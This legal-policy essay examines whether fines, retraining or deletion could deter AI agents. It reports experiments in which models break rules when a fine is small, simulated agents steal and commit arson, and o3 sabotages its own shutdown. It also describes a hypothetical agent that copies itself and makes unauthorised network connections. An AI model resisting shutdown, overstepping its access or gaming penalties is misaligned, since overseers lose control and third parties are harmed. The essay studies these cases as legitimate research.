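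Lee and colleagues designed their office tasks so that an agent could always comply by stopping and reporting back, but stopping is not always enough on a street. The delivery robot in Chandler stopped, but the police had ordered it to turn around, so it did not comply. A model that had learned to stop whenever a rule and a task conflicted would do well in the office test but would still have failed to follow the order in Chandler.

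## Whether duties and sanctions placed on a robot would work

A court that fined the delivery robot for driving through the closed road might want to change the robot's behavior, influence other machines and their owners, or satisfy people who want someone to answer for the breach. These are Hage's three purposes of liability. The court might also want to compensate anyone the robot injured. Whether a fine would achieve any of this depends less on whether the robot made a choice than on the robot's goals and whose money is used to pay the fine.

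### Deterring a machine

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. If *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of getting caught and *F* the penalty, a calculating offender complies only if

$$pF \ge G$$

A trading agent that could make 50,000 by manipulating a market, with a one in ten chance of getting caught, would therefore have to face a penalty of at least 500,000.

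Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI crime'*, apply this reasoning to machines. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates markets despite its designer's best efforts to prevent this. *Crimes without criminals* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2025) defines hard AI crime as harmful conduct that no human planned or could have foreseen. In their view, the machine is not criminally responsible either, so nobody deserves punishment. They suggest focusing on deterrence instead of looking for someone to blame. An AI agent might come closer than any human to the perfectly calculating criminal that economists have long imagined, because it can weigh a penalty like any other loss.

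A research project at the Max Planck Institute would build an "AI deterrence formula" into AI agents. The project compares the agents to children, who can break a rule intentionally but whom the law does not punish. Only humans would face punishment, either for leaving out the formula or for delegating carelessly.

A penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with something the agent is pursuing. Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. A fine is more likely to deter a trading agent, whose task is to make money, than a delivery robot, whose task is unaffected by a fine imposed months later.

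Engineers could make the robot count fines as costs, or they could try to make it treat a police line as binding. Counting fines as costs helps when rules conflict, because the robot would cross a police line to avoid hitting a child if the penalty for hitting the child were higher. But it would also break any rule whenever the benefit outweighed the penalty, as Holmes's bad man does. Kolt adds that giving machines humanlike interests could backfire, because an agent that valued its own money might have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

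### Testing threats and penalties

In the toner experiment, Okamoto and colleagues varied the fine as well as the wording of the rule. The cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Compliance would therefore break even under a $2,400 fine only if an audit were certain, but under a $7,200 fine a one in three chance of an audit would be enough.

Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt said that regulation required certified suppliers but mentioned no fine. Adding an unlikely fine of $2,400 reduced its compliance to 34 percent, and a likely fine of $7,200 brought it back to 100 percent. Five of the twelve models complied every time with or without the small fine.

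Becker's formula explains the recovery but not the drop, since a small fine should deter slightly more than no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a 2000 study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents regarded the fine as a price. A simpler explanation is that the prompt mentioning the small fine also indicated that enforcement was weak, whereas a model given no information about enforcement may act as if it is strict.

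News that another company had been punished also increased compliance. With a more neutral wording of the rule and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time, but this rose to 92 percent when the prompt added that another company had paid a fine. In all these tests, however, the fine would have fallen on the company and the models had nothing of their own to lose, so the results are better evidence for fining companies than for fining machines.

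Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, imposed sanctions on the agents themselves. They put ten agents, all running on Grok models, in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. In one of their studies, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and the software immediately sanctioned the offender if it could confirm the report. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the same agent committed another crime, typically within an hour of simulated time.

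A single agent called Anchor received 54 of the sanctions, which makes the failure of deterrence less clear than it looks. Anchor's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict, not as a drawback. The experiment mostly shows that a penalty does not deter an agent when the penalty serves the agent's goal. In an earlier study, the other nine agents committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 under one version of enforcement and 9 under another. The threat may have deterred them, although the runs varied a great deal and victims reported few crimes.

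Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tried software that blocked criminal actions before they took effect, and no crimes occurred. The researchers helped design the software, but any reliable block would have had the same result. A company can similarly program a robot to brake at a closed road, provided that something detects the closure.

The results of two other experiments seem to conflict. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime rates fell as the stated punishment became more severe. But the models were playing people, so the result may show only that they can imitate how people respond to punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which four players receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. When players could pay to punish one another, final-round contributions rose by about twelve tokens among human players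 and fell slightly among AI agents.

Asking a model whether a penalty would deter it would not help much. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that what models said about taking shortcuts did not predict whether they took them. One cue cut cheating by the model Kimi K3 from 95 to 43 percent, but the cue's effect varied from model to model. A legislature that set one scale of fines for all AI agents would therefore be guessing how most of them would react.

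### Sanctions and repairs

Fines, suspension, retraining and deletion can all follow a breach, but they do not all work as threats. A sanction deters only those who foresee it and would rather avoid it, whereas a repair such as retraining changes the machine even if the machine did not foresee it.

| Measure | What it does directly | When the threat of it could deter | Sanction or repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
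| Fine | Takes money from a fund or from the owner | When the robot needs the money for its goals | Sanction |
| Suspension | Keeps the robot off the road for a time | When lost time would frustrate its goals | A safety measure that can also be a sanction |
| Retraining | Changes how the model responds | When the robot wants to keep its present aims | Mainly a repair |
| Deletion | Removes one copy, or every copy | When the robot wants to keep running | A safety measure that can also be a sanction |

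Of the four, retraining is the most useful in the closed-road case, because it can make every robot in the fleet respond better to police barriers. It is also the least like punishment. Nobody would wait for a verdict before fixing a robot that drove past the police, and the retraining should last as long as the fix takes, regardless of how serious the offence was.

Threatening to retrain or delete a machine could make it more dangerous. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. A machine that responds to the threat of deletion has a reason to obey the rule, but also a reason to hide its breaches. Human offenders have the same two reasons,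 but they cannot copy themselves to another computer.

### Which machine broke the rule?

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults models from other companies and sends out cheap agents to examine his router. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's access point without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

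Arbel and colleagues distinguish two questions for a court. Thin identity concerns which human is behind an action, and thick identity concerns which AI agent took it. They define an agent as whatever set of programs pursues a stable and coherent set of goals. They think law needs both kinds of identity. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable, since the employee knew his own plans and could most easily have stopped. AI agents also make decisions that nobody reviews, and reviewing them all would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

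The argument depends on the employee fearing prison whatever happens to Walmart, and a delivery robot has no comparable fear. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent with a goal will avoid whatever makes the goal harder to reach, just as it switches to another tool when one fails. They do not claim that AI agents are conscious or fear anything.

On this account, a penalty has to fall on the agent whose goals it would frustrate. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a law that punishes Anna whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, nothing deters Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. But if the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything while Betty carries on, and the law should treat them as one agent.

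The same problem arises if one language model steers a fleet of 500 delivery robots. If each copy's goal is only to complete its own delivery, deleting a copy for driving through a closed road will not deter the other 499. If they share the goal of completing all the company's deliveries, losing one robot is only a small setback. The company probably does not know which goal the copies have, and asking the model would not settle it.

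Updates make a robot's identity even harder to establish. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares rule-breaking across 44 model versions with human criminal careers. It cites earlier experiments in which rule-breaking depended mainly on which model was acting, as if each model had a stable propensity. This would be a reason to keep a record for each version rather than each robot. But in the toner and office tests, the same model could behave very differently when a deadline or the source of a rule changed, so a version's record would have to include the circumstances of each breach.

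Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid counting AI agents altogether. They would create an "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, which humans own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. Its human owners register it and disclose who they are.
2. An AI manager receives a secure digital key, and the law treats an action as the A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's digital certificate.
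3. The manager can give other AI agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100.
4. If the A-corp commits a wrong, the law takes its assets, regardless of which AI agent inside it was at fault.

An AI agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal. The manager therefore has a reason to share the key only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly lose their assets and disappear. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect the remaining A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, even though nobody has worked out how many AI systems each contains.

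The A-corp is a clever use of the company form, which already lets courts fine a business without identifying the employee at fault. It suits an AI agent that manages a business for years. It is less suitable for a model whose only aim is to deliver lunch by noon, because that model would readily spend the whole fund by then. A-corps run by such models would eventually fail, but only after doing some harm.

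Certificates are also better at tracing contracts and payments than accidents. A bank can refuse a transfer that has no certificate, but a robot does not sign anything when it hits a pedestrian, so a number plate would identify its owner more reliably. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes finding the owner by registering AI agents as legal objects and tying each one to an identified legal person. This would provide thin identity without creating a new kind of legal subject, and thin identity may be all a court needs for a delivery robot.

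Registration matters even if legislators create a new kind of company. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel and colleagues complain that Argentina's bill for automated companies makes each company pay for the harm its agents cause but does not require the registries or digital keys that would show which company's agents were involved. They argue that personhood with registration and revocable credentials would be "a leash", in reply to Harari's objection that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to human institutions.

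### A robot with too little to lose

Suppose a delivery robot is a legal person with its own assets, like the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament once suggested. Each year it has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that costs 1,000,000. Better sensors and slower driving would cut that chance to 1 percent and cost 6,000 a year. These precautions are worth taking because they would reduce the expected annual loss by 10,000.

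But the robot has only 100,000 and cannot pay more than it has. Without the extra care it expects to pay 2,000 a year in damages, and with it 1,000. Care therefore saves the robot 1,000 and costs it 6,000. In general, an entity with assets *A* that might cause a loss *L* has a reason to pay *c* for care that reduces the chance of the loss from *p₀* to *p₁* only if

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times \min(A, L) > c$$

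| The robot's assets | Yearly saving from care that costs 6,000 | Does care pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | No |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | No |
| 600,000 | 6,000 | It breaks even |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Yes |

Underfunded companies run by people have the same incentive, but their managers may take care anyway because they fear prosecution or would hate to hurt someone. A robot that only calculates costs will always skip that care. The better a robot fits Nerantzi and Sartor's theory, the more its funding matters.

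Owners could also arrange for each robot to own very little. A company with ten robots and 1,000,000 in assets has a reason to pay for care on all ten, because an accident with any of them could cost it everything. If it sets up ten entities with one robot and 100,000 each, none of them has a reason to pay, although the total is the same. Putting three robots in each entity would not solve the problem, since 300,000 is only half of what is needed.

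Claudio Zucca's November 2026 paper on personhood for AI entities examines how owners can evade a capital requirement that applies to each entity. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split their business among many of them. Zucca finds that even entities of a few units keep most of the protection from liability.

Many robots may also run on the same model. A shared fund can normally pay for accidents because they happen at different times. But if an update made a model misread police barriers, every robot that used it might drive through one at about the same time, and a fund of ordinary size could not pay for all the damage. The developer is in the best position to prevent such a defect, yet Zucca argues that under current rules the developer bears only a small part of the loss.

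Solvency rules do little to correct this. Insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to keep the chance of insolvency in any year to 0.5 percent. A defect with a 0.4 percent chance of causing harm in any year might therefore require no extra capital. A developer that reduced the chance to 0.1 percent would make people safer without lowering its capital requirement.

Zucca would add up liability across all entities under common control, make developers liable for harm from defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to pay for it. He calculates that, to have the right incentive, developers would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the businesses using their models cannot pay. By comparison, banks that bundle loans and sell them to investors may keep as little as 5 percent of the risk.

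### Hiding behind robots

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people would use robots with legal personality to shield themselves from liability, and that such robots could violate other people's rights without anyone being able to hold them to account. A legal person with no money and no body to imprison can lose a lawsuit without consequences.

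A similar case had already arisen in international law. The International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organisation that supported tin prices, collapsed in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the member governments were not liable for those debts, even though they had set up the Council and made its decisions, because the Council was a separate legal person.

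Supporters of robot liability have three main replies, and each solves part of the problem. The simplest is to require each robot to hold a minimum amount of capital. In the example above, just over 600,000 would make care worthwhile. But a fleet of a thousand robots would tie up more than 600 million, and the victim of a 1,000,000 accident could still be almost 400,000 short.

Compulsory insurance could pay the victim in full at a much lower cost to the owner. It encourages care only if insurers can identify safer robots and charge less to cover them. Lawfare reports that some participants in the Cambridge workshop doubted insurance would have this effect, because insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies improve their security. A delivery robot may be easier to insure than a computer network, since an insurer can count its accidents per mile. Rare defects that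 affect a whole fleet would still be hard to price.

The strongest reply is to keep the owner and the developer liable alongside the robot. If the owner had to pay whatever the robot could not, the full 1,000,000 would be at stake again and the owner would have a reason to buy the better sensors. But then most of the incentive would come from the owner's liability, and the robot's own liability would add little more than a fund that victims can claim from first.

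Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability for the owners of A-corps, at least as a starting point. Owners would lose their investment, courts could still make them pay if they had deliberately underfunded the A-corp, and anyone personally negligent would be liable as usual. They argue that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody. This is less convincing for the robot with 100,000, because its owner could have prevented some of the accidents by giving it more money. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

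### Something to lose by cheating

Property could also make an AI system better behaved by giving it something to gain from cooperation. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans could switch off a powerful AI system that had no rights, or take whatever it produced, so a system whose goals differed from ours would often do best by acting against us first. Knowing this, we would have a reason to act first too. Both sides would be worse off than if they had left each other alone, but neither could trust the other to do so.

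Giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts would change this, because they could then trade with humans. Lawfare quotes Salib and Goldstein as expecting "iterated, small-scale, mutually-beneficial transactions". Each side would risk only a little at a time, and a system that broke one agreement would lose the chance to make others.

Suppose an AI agent earns 1,000 a month from a customer and could gain 20,000 by cheating her once. If it expects to work for her another thirty months, it would lose 30,000 in future earnings by cheating, so it has a reason to keep the agreement. If it expects a new version to replace it in a year, it would lose only 12,000. The argument therefore depends on identity as much as deterrence does, because the agent has to regard the later earnings as its own, or at least as useful for its goals.

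For agents that last long enough, this idea is more attractive than punishment because both sides gain from it. But Salib and Goldstein are concerned with preventing conflict between humans and very capable AI systems, not with traffic offences. The delivery robot makes no contracts of its own. The company could give it an account, but changing its instructions would be simpler.

### Wanting to punish a robot

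Some people want to see a wrongdoer punished even if it does no further good. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that robots will increasingly frustrate this desire. When a robot kills someone, people will look for a culprit, but the robot is not an appropriate target for retribution, and its makers and users may have done nothing bad enough to deserve retribution. Danaher warns that people may then punish a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law.

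Punishing the robot may not close this gap. For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people in two studies. Respondents wanted to punish automated agents, although they did not attribute mental states to them, but they did not believe that the punishment would achieve deterrence or retribution. They were also unwilling to give the agents assets or physical independence, without which a court would have little to take away.

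These findings count only slightly against Hage's assumption that few people would be satisfied by holding machines liable. People can want a robot punished without being satisfied afterwards, and the respondents seem to have expected little from the punishment. If it did satisfy people, there would be another risk. A company whose robot had hurt someone could have it publicly crushed for the price of a new one, and the public might then lose interest in how the company had trained and supervised it.

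### Who should pay on the closed road?

Suppose the penalty for driving through the police closure is 5,000. If the robot owes it, the money has to come from a fund the company set up, so the company pays whether it or the robot is liable. Making the robot liable changes the outcome mainly when the fund runs out, and then it helps the company at the expense of whoever is owed the money.

The company can also do more than the robot to prevent the next breach. It can change the robot's instructions and deadlines, have software block closed roads as soon as the police announce them, or choose a different model, which the robot cannot do for itself. In the toner test, an instruction to obey the law helped some models far more than others, so a company that has to pay for breaches has a reason to find out which kind it is using.

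Leaving liability with humans works less well for the charge of knowingly disobeying the police, which is a minor hard AI crime because nobody at the company knew about the closure. Convicting the robot would fit what happened better than fining the company for carelessness, but it would not deter a robot whose only goal is to deliver lunch, and people apparently would not expect the conviction to achieve much. If a court attributed the robot's conduct to the company, as Gervais and Nay propose, it would not need to punish the robot.

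The case for a sanction on the machine itself is stronger for a trading agent that runs for years, controls its own budget and has an owner nobody can find. Freezing the budget would stop the agent from trading, and the prospect of losing their own budgets might deter similar agents. But a court could freeze the budget without giving the agent any duties, much as the United States once brought an action against 422 casks of wine.
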